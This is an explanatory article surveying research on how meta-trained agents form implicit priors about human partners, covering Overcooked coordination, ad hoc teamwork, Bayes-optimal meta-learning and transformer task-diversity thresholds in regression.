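# The implicit priors about people that meta-trained agents absorb

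## Background: agents that must work with people they have not met

Robots and software agents that work with people usually practise first with simulated partners. For example, a kitchen robot might train with a few programmed cooks who all fill the pot nearest the door, walk round the table clockwise and fetch a dish only when the soup is ready. The robot learns to fit in with them. It then starts work with a person who prefers the other pot, walks anticlockwise and gets the dishes out early. The person's way is just as good, but the robot waits at the first pot for onions that never come, and the two block each other's path. Whether the robot recovers, and how fast, depends largely on the cooks it trained with.

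The vocabulary for such cases comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that selects the next action, or assigns probabilities to the possible actions, based on what the agent has observed. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a shift in the kitchen, and reward is the number that scores what happens during it. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the agent's neural network, to increase the total reward over an episode.

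A partner is whoever the agent acts with, which is another program during training and a person during use. A partner type is one way a partner may behave, written as a rule that maps what has happened so far to the next action. "Fill the nearest pot, and walk clockwise" is a rough example. The partner pool is the set of partners an agent meets in training, and the partner distribution is that pool together with how often the agent meets each partner.

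### The rules of Overcooked

Much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this version to make coordination hard, and described it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players control cooks in a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They take onions from a dispenser, put three in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20 points. At every step, each player picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the cook is facing. The experiments measured the reward earned over 400 steps.

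The kitchen layouts make the game difficult. One of the five original kitchens is so cramped that the cooks keep colliding, another is a ring that both must travel around, and in a third, neither cook can serve a dish alone. The game is still a standard test. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, includes all five kitchens.

Because the players share one score, an agent that misjudges its partner hurts both of them. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to contrast this with competitive games such as chess. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

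A best response is the behaviour that scores highest against a given partner or distribution of partners. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot. This was a sound response to a copy, but the human players used both pots, and an agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one.

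A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. In the ring-shaped kitchen, clockwise and anticlockwise traffic work equally well. The same agents usually expected one direction for any given part of the task, whereas the people had no fixed preference. An agent and its human partner would collide repeatedly until the person gave way. The shared score may therefore understate the harm from a mismatch, since some of the points come from the person's effort to work around the agent.

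Conventions also arise when partners can talk. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each of two language-model agents half of a maze map and let them agree on a route in free conversation. In one exchange between two copies of the same model, one copy gave positions as row then column and the other read them as column then row. Either order would have worked if both had used it. Nearly all of the 32 models they tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

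### Prior, posterior and support

A robot cooking with a partner it has not met acts from the start as though some types of cook were more likely than others. Its prior is the set of probabilities it appears to assign to partner types before seeing its partner do anything. A neural network need not contain a list of types, so an observer infers the prior from the network's behavior. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the partner's actions have changed them. The support of the prior is the set of types to which it gives more than zero probability.

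A robot that updates its prior by observing a person can learn that the person belongs to a type that is rare in the prior, but not to one that is absent from it. Suppose the prior gives 98 per cent to cooks who favour the top pot and 2 per cent to cooks who favour the bottom one, and each kind goes to its favourite pot nine times out of ten. A trip to the bottom pot is then nine times as likely from a bottom-pot cook. One such trip reduces the odds against that type from 49:1 to about 5:1, and a second makes that type more likely than the other. The person has to put up with a clumsy start, which lasts longer if the types are harder to tell apart.

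If the prior gives the bottom-pot cook zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because each update multiplies a type's old probability by a measure of how well the type accounts for the latest action. Even after its partner has made a hundred trips to the bottom pot, the robot still acts as though it were working with a top-pot cook who makes many mistakes. Such a prior is misspecified, meaning that its support does not contain the partner's true type. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between low and zero probability for a teammate who changes type partway through. The learner may be slow to recognize a type it thought improbable, and may never recognize one to which it gave zero probability.

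*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes a grid game in which several agents hunt a moving target. An agent choosing among known types could do well even when its teammates' true types were missing from its list, as long as the list included sufficiently similar ones. Similarity depends on the task. A cook who walks a little slowly resembles the standard cook for most purposes, but one who walks the other way round the ring does not, even though its rule differs from the standard cook's by a single word.

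### Opponent modelling, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Researchers have come at the unfamiliar partner from several directions, and their assumptions about that partner differ.

Opponent modelling means predicting what another agent will do, or inferring what it believes or wants. Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes in part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the other agent. The name comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, but the methods apply equally to allies, and many researchers now say "agent modelling". The other agent need not be new or friendly. In type-based reasoning, one branch of this work, the designer supplies a set of types and a prior over them, and the agent updates the probabilities as it observes the other agent. The types may come from an expert, from records of earlier encounters or from an automatic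 procedure. Mirsky and colleagues note that designers commonly make all types equally likely at the start. This is also an assumption about people, because the forecast then depends on how finely they are divided into types.

In ad hoc teamwork, a single agent must join teammates it has never met and be useful to them. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set this as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They compared it to a pick-up game of football, and to strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training. The agent shares a goal with its teammates but cannot arrange anything with them beforehand or reprogram them. Stone and colleagues pictured a solution as a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising which class is present.

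They also proposed a test in which the tester draws a competent team from a pool of potential teammates, replaces one random member with a candidate agent and records the team's score. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. A teammate counts as competent if at least one team drawn from the pool that includes them reaches a minimum expected score on every task. A person who works well only with partners unlike any in the pool would not meet this condition.

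*JaxAHT* describes current practice in three stages: build a set of training teammates, train the agent with them, and score it with teammates it has not met. The final score is an average over the test teammates, usually with equal weight for each. Because a poor score may come from a weak teammate, the JaxAHT library divides each result by an estimate of the best that any agent could achieve with that teammate. The average can still hide a failure, because if one of fifty equally weighted test teammates behaves unusually, an agent that is useless with that teammate loses at most two per cent of the available score.

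Zero-shot coordination, in its original form, is a narrower problem than ad hoc teamwork. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of several firms building self-driving cars that must deal with one another on the road. The firms cannot agree on particular manoeuvres, but they can agree on a training method, and the problem is which one to choose. The agents have fixed policies and no time to learn about each other. Each may also assume that its partner was built for exactly this situation, an assumption that ad hoc teamwork does not allow.

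The difference shows in a game where two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine have no labels, so two players who each choose among them at random match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one both players can single out, and Hu and colleagues' method selects it.

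Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, apply ad hoc teamwork to the same game, treating it as a best response to a distribution of team members. If those members all trained with copies of themselves, each has settled on one of the nine 1-point levers, but the agent can't know which. The best response is to choose at random among the nine. An agent that pulled the 0.9 lever would score nothing with these partners, but 0.9 with a partner trained by Hu and colleagues' method. The rules are the same in both cases, so the right action depends entirely on what is assumed about the partner.

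The terms "zero-shot coordination" and "ad hoc teamwork" have since come to overlap. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the case of ad hoc teamwork where all agents receive identical rewards. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses "zero-shot coordination" for any coordination with unseen partners without prior arrangement, which is close to Stone and colleagues' original challenge. This looser sense suits work with people better, because people have not been trained for zero-shot play. Hu and colleagues found in preliminary tests with the card game Hanabi that their agents scored higher with human players than agents trained with copies of themselves did, but their theoretical argument covers only partners who follow the same method.

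### Fixed weights, changing memory

An agent can learn to assess a partner without anyone writing down a list of partner types. Meta-training means training an agent with memory on many tasks or partners, so that it learns to adapt within an episode without changing its weights. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot chef. Training it from scratch in each customer's kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous, so its makers train it on a distribution of kitchens, and it learns how to find its way around a new one. In the same way, a robot trained with many different cooks can learn to adapt to a new cook.

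Meta-training has two loops, one inside the other. At the start of an episode, the training program draws a partner from a pool without telling the agent which one. In the inner loop, the two play together, and the agent's memory stores information about what the partner does. The policy's choices depend on that memory, while its weights stay fixed. In the outer loop, which runs across many episodes, the training program adjusts the weights so that the agent uses its memory in ways that earn more reward. The program then clears the memory and draws another partner.

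The outer loop stops once the agent is in use. The agent starts with the same weights and an empty memory for each new person, so its first move in a given situation follows the same policy for everyone. Anything it expects of people in general must therefore be stored in its weights, which were shaped by training with the partner pool.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, demonstrate the inner loop in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The researchers trained an agent against opponents that each followed a rule of five numbers: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent received no label for its opponent,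 but within a single episode of 100 rounds it identified the opponent's strategy and moved to the best response. The pool of opponents contained every rule of this form, but none that looked two rounds back, as a person who forgives one betrayal but not two in a row would do.

Memory and a varied pool do not guarantee such adaptation. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents on recorded play with 80 teammates in a harder version of Overcooked, where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. All 80 had learned by trial and error, whereas the test teammates followed hand-written rules. In familiar kitchens, two leading methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points with the test teammates, and an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. Scores stayed flat as the agents gained experience with the same teammate.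 The test teammates' unfamiliar style may not fully explain these results, since Jing and colleagues report that the weakness persisted in further checks that included unseen teammates who had learned by trial and error.

Beck and colleagues describe a trade-off in meta-training: the agent learns faster in use but may generalise less well to tasks unlike those in training. The problem is worse when the new task lies outside the support of the training distribution. When the task is to work with a person, that person bears the consequences of poor generalisation. The same concern applies to language-model assistants, some of which now train against user simulators (language models that play the user in a conversation). In both cases the developers choose the training partners, usually without input from the people who will later work with the agent. What does such an agent assume about people,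 and how does that harm those who don't fit its assumptions?

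## How a distribution of partners becomes a prior

Meta-training rewards an agent for its average score over all the partners it meets. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that, under certain conditions, the policy with the best average score starts with the training distribution as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Their result covers tasks of any kind, including those that vary in which unknown partner the agent meets.

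### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot trains with simulated walkers in a corridor too narrow for two. In each episode it meets one walker several times. At each meeting, the walker pushes ahead or hangs back while the robot simultaneously chooses to go or wait. In the partner distribution, 90 per cent of walkers are yielders, who push ahead at 20 per cent of meetings, and 10 per cent are pushers, who push ahead at 80 per cent. The robot gains 1 point if it goes while the walker hangs back, loses 1 point if both go, and scores nothing if it waits. It isn't told which type of walker it is meeting.

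The quantity to maximise is the expected return under the partner distribution:

J(π) = Σ p(θ) × E[R | π, θ], summed over all partner types θ

Here π is the robot's policy, p(θ) is the probability of drawing type θ, and R is the total reward in an episode. In the corridor, J is 0.9 times the average total reward with yielders plus 0.1 times the average total reward with pushers.

The training program estimates this sum from random samples instead of calculating it directly. It repeatedly draws a walker, runs an episode and records the return. The average of these returns is a Monte Carlo estimate of J, and it approaches J as the episodes accumulate because each type of walker turns up in proportion to its probability. The 10 per cent figure affects the robot only through how often it meets a pusher.

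### Why the best average is Bayes-optimal

Of 10,000 training episodes, 9,000 involve yielders and 1,000 involve pushers. About 1,800 of the yielder episodes (20 per cent) and 800 of the pusher episodes (80 per cent) open with a push. The table gives the counts for longer runs of pushes.

| Pushes so far, with no hanging back | Episodes with yielders | Episodes with pushers | Share of pushers | Chance that the walker pushes next | Share of pushers if the pool were evenly split |
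|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 800 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 360 | 640 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 72 | 512 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The shares of pushers equal the posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule. After one push, for example, the rule gives (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31. Sorting the episodes by what the robot had seen produced these shares without anyone applying the rule. Ortega and colleagues call such training data "Bayes-filtered".

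The 2,600 episodes that open with a push look the same to the robot, so it must follow one policy in all of them. Going at the next meeting gains it 0.23 points on average, so it should go. After two pushes, going would lose 0.17 points on average, so it should wait. A person who always pushes will therefore collide with this robot twice before it gives way, whereas a robot trained with an evenly split pool would give way after the first push.

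The argument holds for any set of partners. The probability of a particular history with a partner of type θ is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the probabilities of that type's responses. The agent does not know the type, so its action probabilities after a given history are the same for every type and cancel when types are compared. The posterior is therefore proportional to p(θ) times the probability of the partner's responses. If episodes are grouped by their history up to some moment, each group contributes to J its probability times its average return, weighted by that posterior. To maximise J, a policy must choose the action with the highest posterior-weighted value after every history it can reach, which makes it Bayes-optimal for the partner distribution.

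The values in this calculation include future rewards, so a Bayes-optimal agent may give up some reward early to find out what kind of partner it has. The corridor robot has no reason to do this because, whether it goes or waits, it sees what the walker does.

### What the memory and the weights hold

Each push multiplies the odds that the walker is a pusher by four, and each time the walker hangs back, the odds are divided by four. The robot therefore only needs to remember the number of pushes minus the number of times the walker hung back. Statisticians call this a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the task.

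The robot goes while the number is 1 or less and waits once it reaches 2. Only this threshold reflects the partner distribution. It would be 4 if one walker in a hundred were a pusher, and 1 if the pool were evenly split. The robot contains a counter and the threshold, but no separate record of how many people push.

Ortega and colleagues looked for a structure of this kind in a small neural network. They trained it to predict sequences of ten tosses from coins with unknown biases. If every bias is equally likely, the optimal probability for heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). Calculating it requires only the counts of heads and tails, so the order of the tosses doesn't matter. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the layout closely resembled a grid of these counts.

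Designers can also write a prior down. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes a prior over human policies that designers calculate from a model of the environment and the reward the person is seeking, before the agent meets anyone. The agent then updates this prior based on the person's actions during the episode. Anyone can read and dispute the assumptions behind such a prior, but a meta-trained agent's assumptions aren't written down anywhere.

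The theory also limits how much worse an agent can be at predicting a partner of a rare type. Ortega and colleagues compare the agent with a predictor that knew the partner's true type θ from the start. The agent's total extra prediction loss over an episode of any length is at most log(1/p(θ)), where p(θ) is the type's share of partners. In base 2, this is 3.3 bits for a type with a 10 per cent share and 6.6 bits for a type with a 1 per cent share, where one bit is the loss from giving a probability of one half to something that then happens. There is no limit for a type with zero probability. A person of a rare type faces this extra loss again in every new episode.

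### Conditions on the result

The derivation holds only if training finds the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The network must also be able to represent that policy, its memory must start every episode in the same state, and the partner it meets in deployment must be of a type included in the training distribution. Real training often violates one or more of these conditions, and the learned prior can then differ from the training distribution.

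An agent's behaviour also depends on what the training program rewards. Some agents learn by predicting the action of an expert who knows the partner's type. In the corridor, such an expert would go with yielders and wait for pushers. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent trained in this way picks each action with the probability that the expert would choose it, a strategy called Thompson sampling. It would wait at 10 per cent of first meetings, and at 31 per cent of second meetings if the walker pushed at the first. The robot that maximises its return would go every time in both situations. A person walking towards these two agents would see them behave differently, even though they have the same prior.

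Developers may also meta-train a system without meaning to. Ortega and colleagues describe a learner that has limited memory and trains on one long stream of data with no marked episodes. Its memory must keep returning to some state, and each stretch between two returns works like a separate episode from a different source. They point out that developers cannot easily control what a system learns in this way.

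### A test on coins, dice and slot machines

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. None of the tasks involved a partner. In ten of them, the agent predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as coin tosses or rolls of a three-sided die. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with newly drawn hidden values, such as the coin's bias. The agents were LSTMs, a common type of neural network with memory.

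Three of the prediction tasks used coins and differed only in the distribution of biases. In one, every bias was equally likely, so the optimal probability for heads is 1/2 before the first toss and 2/3 after a single head. In another, most coins favoured tails, and the optimal probabilities are 1/6 and 2/7. Both predictors have seen the same toss, so the difference comes entirely from the coins in the training distribution.

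For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each agent's probabilities were from the optimal ones, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over 500 episodes. For the bandit tasks, where several policies can be equally good, they compared rewards instead. They trained ten agents on each task. The agents differed from one another early in training, but all ended up behaving almost exactly like the optimal solution. They needed memory to do this, and networks that saw only the last few steps did much worse.

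Two systems can behave alike and still work differently inside, so the researchers also tested whether each could simulate the other. They fed the same inputs to the trained network and the optimal agent, and trained a second network to translate the internal states of one into those of the other. They then checked whether the translated states produced the right outputs. Translation worked well from the trained network to the optimal agent but was less reliable in the other direction, probably because the trained network keeps distinctions that the optimal agent drops. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the trained network may be in a different state after each, and a translation from the optimal agent's state cannot determine which.

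One weakness of comparing internal states is that, in many of the tasks, the states of untrained networks could be translated about as accurately as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network keeps a distinct trace of every history. An agent's memory can therefore contain information about a partner that does not affect what the agent does.

### From coins to partners

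Unlike a coin, a partner reacts to what the agent does. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent's goal as maximizing expected return within a single game, with the other players drawn from a prior distribution over policies. This objective is J, with each θ standing for a policy that may depend on the history of the game and so can react to the agent. The exact solution is infeasible to compute in all but the smallest games, so the paper's method, MeLIBA, learns an approximation.

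MeLIBA trains two networks together. The first takes the history of the game and produces a belief about each partner, expressed as a mean and an uncertainty for each of a few numbers. Some of these numbers represent the partner's lasting character, and the rest represent a state of mind that may change from move to move. The network learns them by predicting the partner's future actions. The second network chooses the agent's action from the current situation and the belief, including its uncertainty.

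The first test was the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 8 points and the second gets 0. Both get 1 point if both swerve, and both lose 1 if they crash. MeLIBA played 13 rounds against one of three hand-coded opponents, which swerved after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The best strategy is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves too, which reveals its type. After that, the agent should swerve just often enough to make the opponent swerve again, and go straight when it does. MeLIBA learned this strategy. Its belief about the opponent's character separated the three types within one or two rounds, and the changeable part of the belief tracked the number of swerves. MeLIBA used this accurate belief to exploit the opponent, which its reward encouraged.

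In the second test, Treasure Hunt, two players on a grid collected coloured coins and took them to banks of the matching colour. Two of the three hand-coded partners collected only one colour, and the third alternated. The agent did best if it worked out its partner's preference and collected the other coins. MeLIBA scored 10.1. An agent that could not adapt to its partner scored 1.3, and a recurrent agent with memory but no separate belief network scored 7.7.

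Of the three agents, the plain one is closest to the kind Ortega and colleagues analyse, and it had learned the optimal strategy in Chicken. In Treasure Hunt it performed much worse than MeLIBA, even though there were only three partner types, all in the training pool. Zintgraf and colleagues could partly read the partner's type from the agent's memory, and more accurately as the episode went on. They suggest that the agent may not have learned to use this information.

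A plain agent can do better when its partner's traits bear directly on its own choices. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained one in Overcooked with artificial partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. The agent decided which job its partner did and learned from the task reward alone. With partners it had not met in training, it delivered more soup than an agent without memory or one that had trained with a single partner. It also tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster.

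The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of an episode but improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. They did much worse on an agent that had trained with the same range of partners but could not influence their jobs. That agent's memory held even less information about a partner's speeds than the memory of the agent trained with a single partner.

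This agrees with the theory, in which memory needs to hold only what affects the best action. If a trait of the training partners never affected what the agent should do, training did not reward the agent for tracking it. The agent may then treat two people who differ only in that trait as the same, even if the difference matters a great deal when it later works with them.

A prior can also cover partners who change. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner partway through about half of the training episodes. They then tested the agent with a partner who was fast at one job, and halfway through they swapped in a partner who was fast at the other. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent gave the new partner the job that suited it. Because its training included sudden changes, the agent had reason to keep tracking what its partner did well.

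### Partners that are learning too

The partners in these experiments all followed rules that stayed the same throughout training. Weis and colleagues, whose agents identified opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, also trained agents against a mixed pool of opponents. In half the episodes the opponent followed a fixed rule defined by five probabilities, and in the other half it was another learning agent. The agent was not told which kind it faced.

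The program drew each of the five probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. This is a strong assumption about opponents, even though it looks neutral. Reciprocity is common among people, but dependable reciprocators are very rare in this half of the pool. For an opponent to copy the agent's last move at least nine times in ten, whatever happened in the previous round, four of the five probabilities must each fall within a particular tenth of the range. Only one draw in 10,000 meets this condition.

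In the mixed pool, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. When they told each agent at the start what kind of opponent it had, the learning agents learned to defect against each other. The same happened when they removed the fixed opponents and trained each agent only with another learner. The fixed opponents therefore led the learners to cooperate with each other, but only when the agents had to work out whom they were facing.

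Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed opponents, so it learned to find the best response to each one within an episode. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by making cooperation the first agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward for itself. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This happened reliably with the researchers' own algorithm, which learns to predict whole games and looks 15 rounds ahead. With a standard method, some pairs went back to defecting.

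The second stage exposes a risk inherent in adapting to partners. If an agent looks for the best response to whatever its partner does, the partner can steer it. The original derivation also does not cover the mixed pool, because it assumes a fixed partner distribution. Half of this pool kept changing as the learners improved, so there was no single distribution for the prior to match.

### From simple tasks to people

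The evidence that meta-trained agents closely match Bayes-optimal behaviour comes from tasks with coins, dice and slot machines. In the game of Chicken, the researchers knew the best strategy and saw agents learn it against three opponents. In Treasure Hunt and Overcooked, they compared agents with one another, so their results show that an agent adapted to its partner but not how close it came to the optimum. None of these experiments included a human partner.

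In harder games, agents may not adapt at all. Jing and colleagues found that their agents failed to improve with experience of a teammate in a version of Overcooked. They enlarged the networks, gave them longer histories and showed them the teammate's actions directly. Some of these changes raised scores in some kitchens, but none produced reliable adaptation. The researchers conclude that the agents seemed to follow one fixed, average policy with everyone. Most of the points came from games with a single family of teammates that could do the job almost alone.

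These failures do not refute the derivation, because the two leading methods in the study learned by predicting recorded actions, and the main tests used a kind of teammate that was absent from training. But a third agent, which trained to maximise its return, adapted no better. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners may therefore have no usable posterior, though its first move still reflects those partners.

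Unlike any of the partners in these experiments, people also learn from one encounter to the next. Zintgraf and colleagues reset their partners' memories before each game and left longer-term learning for future work. A person who collided with the corridor robot yesterday may hang back today, and the robot, with its memory reset, would treat this as evidence that the person is a yielder.

Even a perfectly trained agent is Bayes-optimal only for its partner pool. The corridor robot starts with a prior that 10 per cent of people push because its designers chose that figure. In a building where 60 per cent of people push, waiting at the first meeting with each person would score better on average, but the robot would go, even with the thousandth person it met there.

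## When the learned prior differs from the training distribution

The corridor robot's prior equals its partner distribution only because the calculation assumed perfect training. A real network may be too small to store every partner in the pool, or its memory may be too short to hold the evidence that distinguishes two of them. Training may also stop before a type that appears in one episode in 10,000 has had much effect on the weights. A network also generalises between similar cases, so it may treat 80 training cooks as samples from a continuous range and handle a new cook who falls between them.

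A perfectly trained agent would always give zero probability to a person who is not in the pool, so this kind of generalisation could help them.

### Regression with a limited number of tasks

When a network interacts with partners, it is hard to measure how far it departs from its training distribution, because nobody can calculate the ideal response to every possible partner. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a problem where the ideal is known. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. In each of 16 rounds, the network receives eight input numbers, predicts a target, and then sees the true target. The target is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its hidden number, plus some noise.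 The hidden list corresponds to a partner's type, and the 16 rounds to an episode.

The researchers drew M lists from a bell curve and used only those in training, choosing one at random for each sequence. They then tested the network on the M training lists with fresh data, and on new lists from the same bell curve. They compared its predictions with those of two ideal estimators.

The discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, has the training distribution as its prior. It gives each of the M lists probability 1/M at the start and all other lists zero. After each round it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

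probability of list i ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of list i so far) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance. The estimator predicts using the average of the M lists, weighted by these probabilities. Perfect training would produce exactly this estimator, by the Bayes-optimality result.

Ridge regression has the whole bell curve as its prior, so it can learn any list. Its estimate of the hidden list is

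ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs so far, y contains their targets and I is the identity matrix. This is a least-squares fit pulled towards zero, and the pull matters less as examples accumulate. No estimator does better on new lists.

With up to about 2⁶ (64) training lists, the transformer performed like dMMSE. It was close to optimal on the training lists and poor on new ones. With more lists, it became less like dMMSE and more like ridge regression. It did much better than dMMSE on new lists but worse on the training lists, even though training rewarded only performance on the training lists.

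The threshold that Raventós and colleagues report is much higher, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ lists (16,384 and 32,768). They located it by giving the transformer more training sequences without adding lists. Below the threshold, the extra training moved the transformer away from ridge regression and towards the training lists, while above it the transformer moved closer to ridge regression. They also tested lists halfway between two training lists. On these, the transformer did no better than dMMSE with 2⁵ training lists, fell between the two estimators with 2¹⁰, and matched ridge regression with 2¹⁵.

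Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network remembers the training lists but blurs them together. They replaced each list in dMMSE with a small cloud of similar lists, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new lists, and the transformer still did better. They also tested whether training was too short by training a smaller network four times as long. Its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹², so the threshold depends on the size of the network. The threshold also rose to roughly 2¹⁵ for lists of 16 numbers and 2¹⁶ for lists of 32. It fell when training penalised large weights, although the penalty made predictions worse.

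### What later work changed

The transition also appears in other settings. *Pretraining task diversity* drew its training and test lists from the same bell curve, but *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the transition persists when the training tasks follow a more structured distribution, whatever the test distribution. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies sequences in which each item depends on the one before, with 8 to 1,024 sets of transition probabilities. Throughout training, the network behaved like one of four predictors, two that memorise and two that generalise.

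The length of training matters more than the original result suggests. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three kinds of problem, including regression. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first generalised and then memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that a memorising solution fits the training data better but is more complex, so a network adopts it only after seeing enough data for the better fit to outweigh the complexity. The time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks. A network that generalises may therefore not have trained long enough to memorise. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold, but a longer run might have produced one.

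The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, represented each task as a point on a ten-dimensional sphere and trained transformers only on points within a given angle of one pole. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks worked well on new tasks inside the training region but did worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they worked equally well everywhere. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135 degrees. In ten dimensions, a region of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the sphere, so the networks had to train on most of the possible range before they could handle the rest.

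Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and the angle together. With few tasks, the networks learned only those tasks. With many tasks from a narrow region, they could handle other tasks in that region. They handled all tasks only when trained on many from a wide region. The narrow prior helped when a network had seen only a few examples of a task inside its region, where it predicted better than ordinary least squares, a general-purpose method.

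### How many partners would be enough?

If partners worked like regression tasks, an agent trained with a few dozen would act as though no others existed, and more episodes with the same partners would make this worse. The agent would instead need to train with thousands of distinct partners that together covered most of the ways people behave. Jing and colleagues trained with 80 partners, and another Overcooked study, described below, used 36. In the prisoner's dilemma, Weis and colleagues got enough distinct partners by drawing a new rule for every episode, but those rules still didn't cover most of the ways people behave.

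The figure of 16,384 changes with the network and the length of the lists, so it does not apply directly to people. All the regression tasks share one simple structure, so a network that discovers it can solve any of them. Nobody knows whether people's ways of cooking or driving share a structure that an agent could discover from a pool of programs. The lists were also independent draws from a known distribution, whereas partners produced by one training algorithm may closely resemble one another. These differences suggest that partners are harder. But an agent only needs to distinguish partners who require different responses, and there may be far fewer of these than there are ways people can behave.

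### Inference or compromise

An agent that trained with a varied pool of partners may not infer its partner's type. Suppose half of a robot's training cooks use the top pot and half use the bottom one. For each soup, the robot earns 1 point if it helps at its partner's pot, nothing if it helps at the other, and 0.6 if it fetches dishes, which is useful to either cook. One robot always fetches dishes and earns 6 points over ten soups. A second robot fetches dishes for the first soup, sees which pot its partner uses, and helps there from then on, earning 9.6. Both robots fetch dishes for the first soup whoever their partner is, so a tester has to look at later soups to tell them apart.

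The most direct evidence is whether an agent's score rises as it plays more with the same partner. Jing and colleagues measured this in ICRL4AHT, their benchmark for in-context reinforcement learning in ad hoc teamwork. The agents played with hand-written teammates in six kitchens from training and two new ones. The methods included Algorithm Distillation, which learns by imitating records of a learner improving with one teammate, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict an expert's action from a record of play with the teammate. Each agent played 100 episodes with a teammate, and the researchers subtracted its average score in the first 20 from its average in the last 20. The differences were small for every method.

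| Average score with unfamiliar teammates | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the familiar kitchens | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Familiar kitchen "demo wide" | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Familiar kitchen "test wide" | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| Two new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

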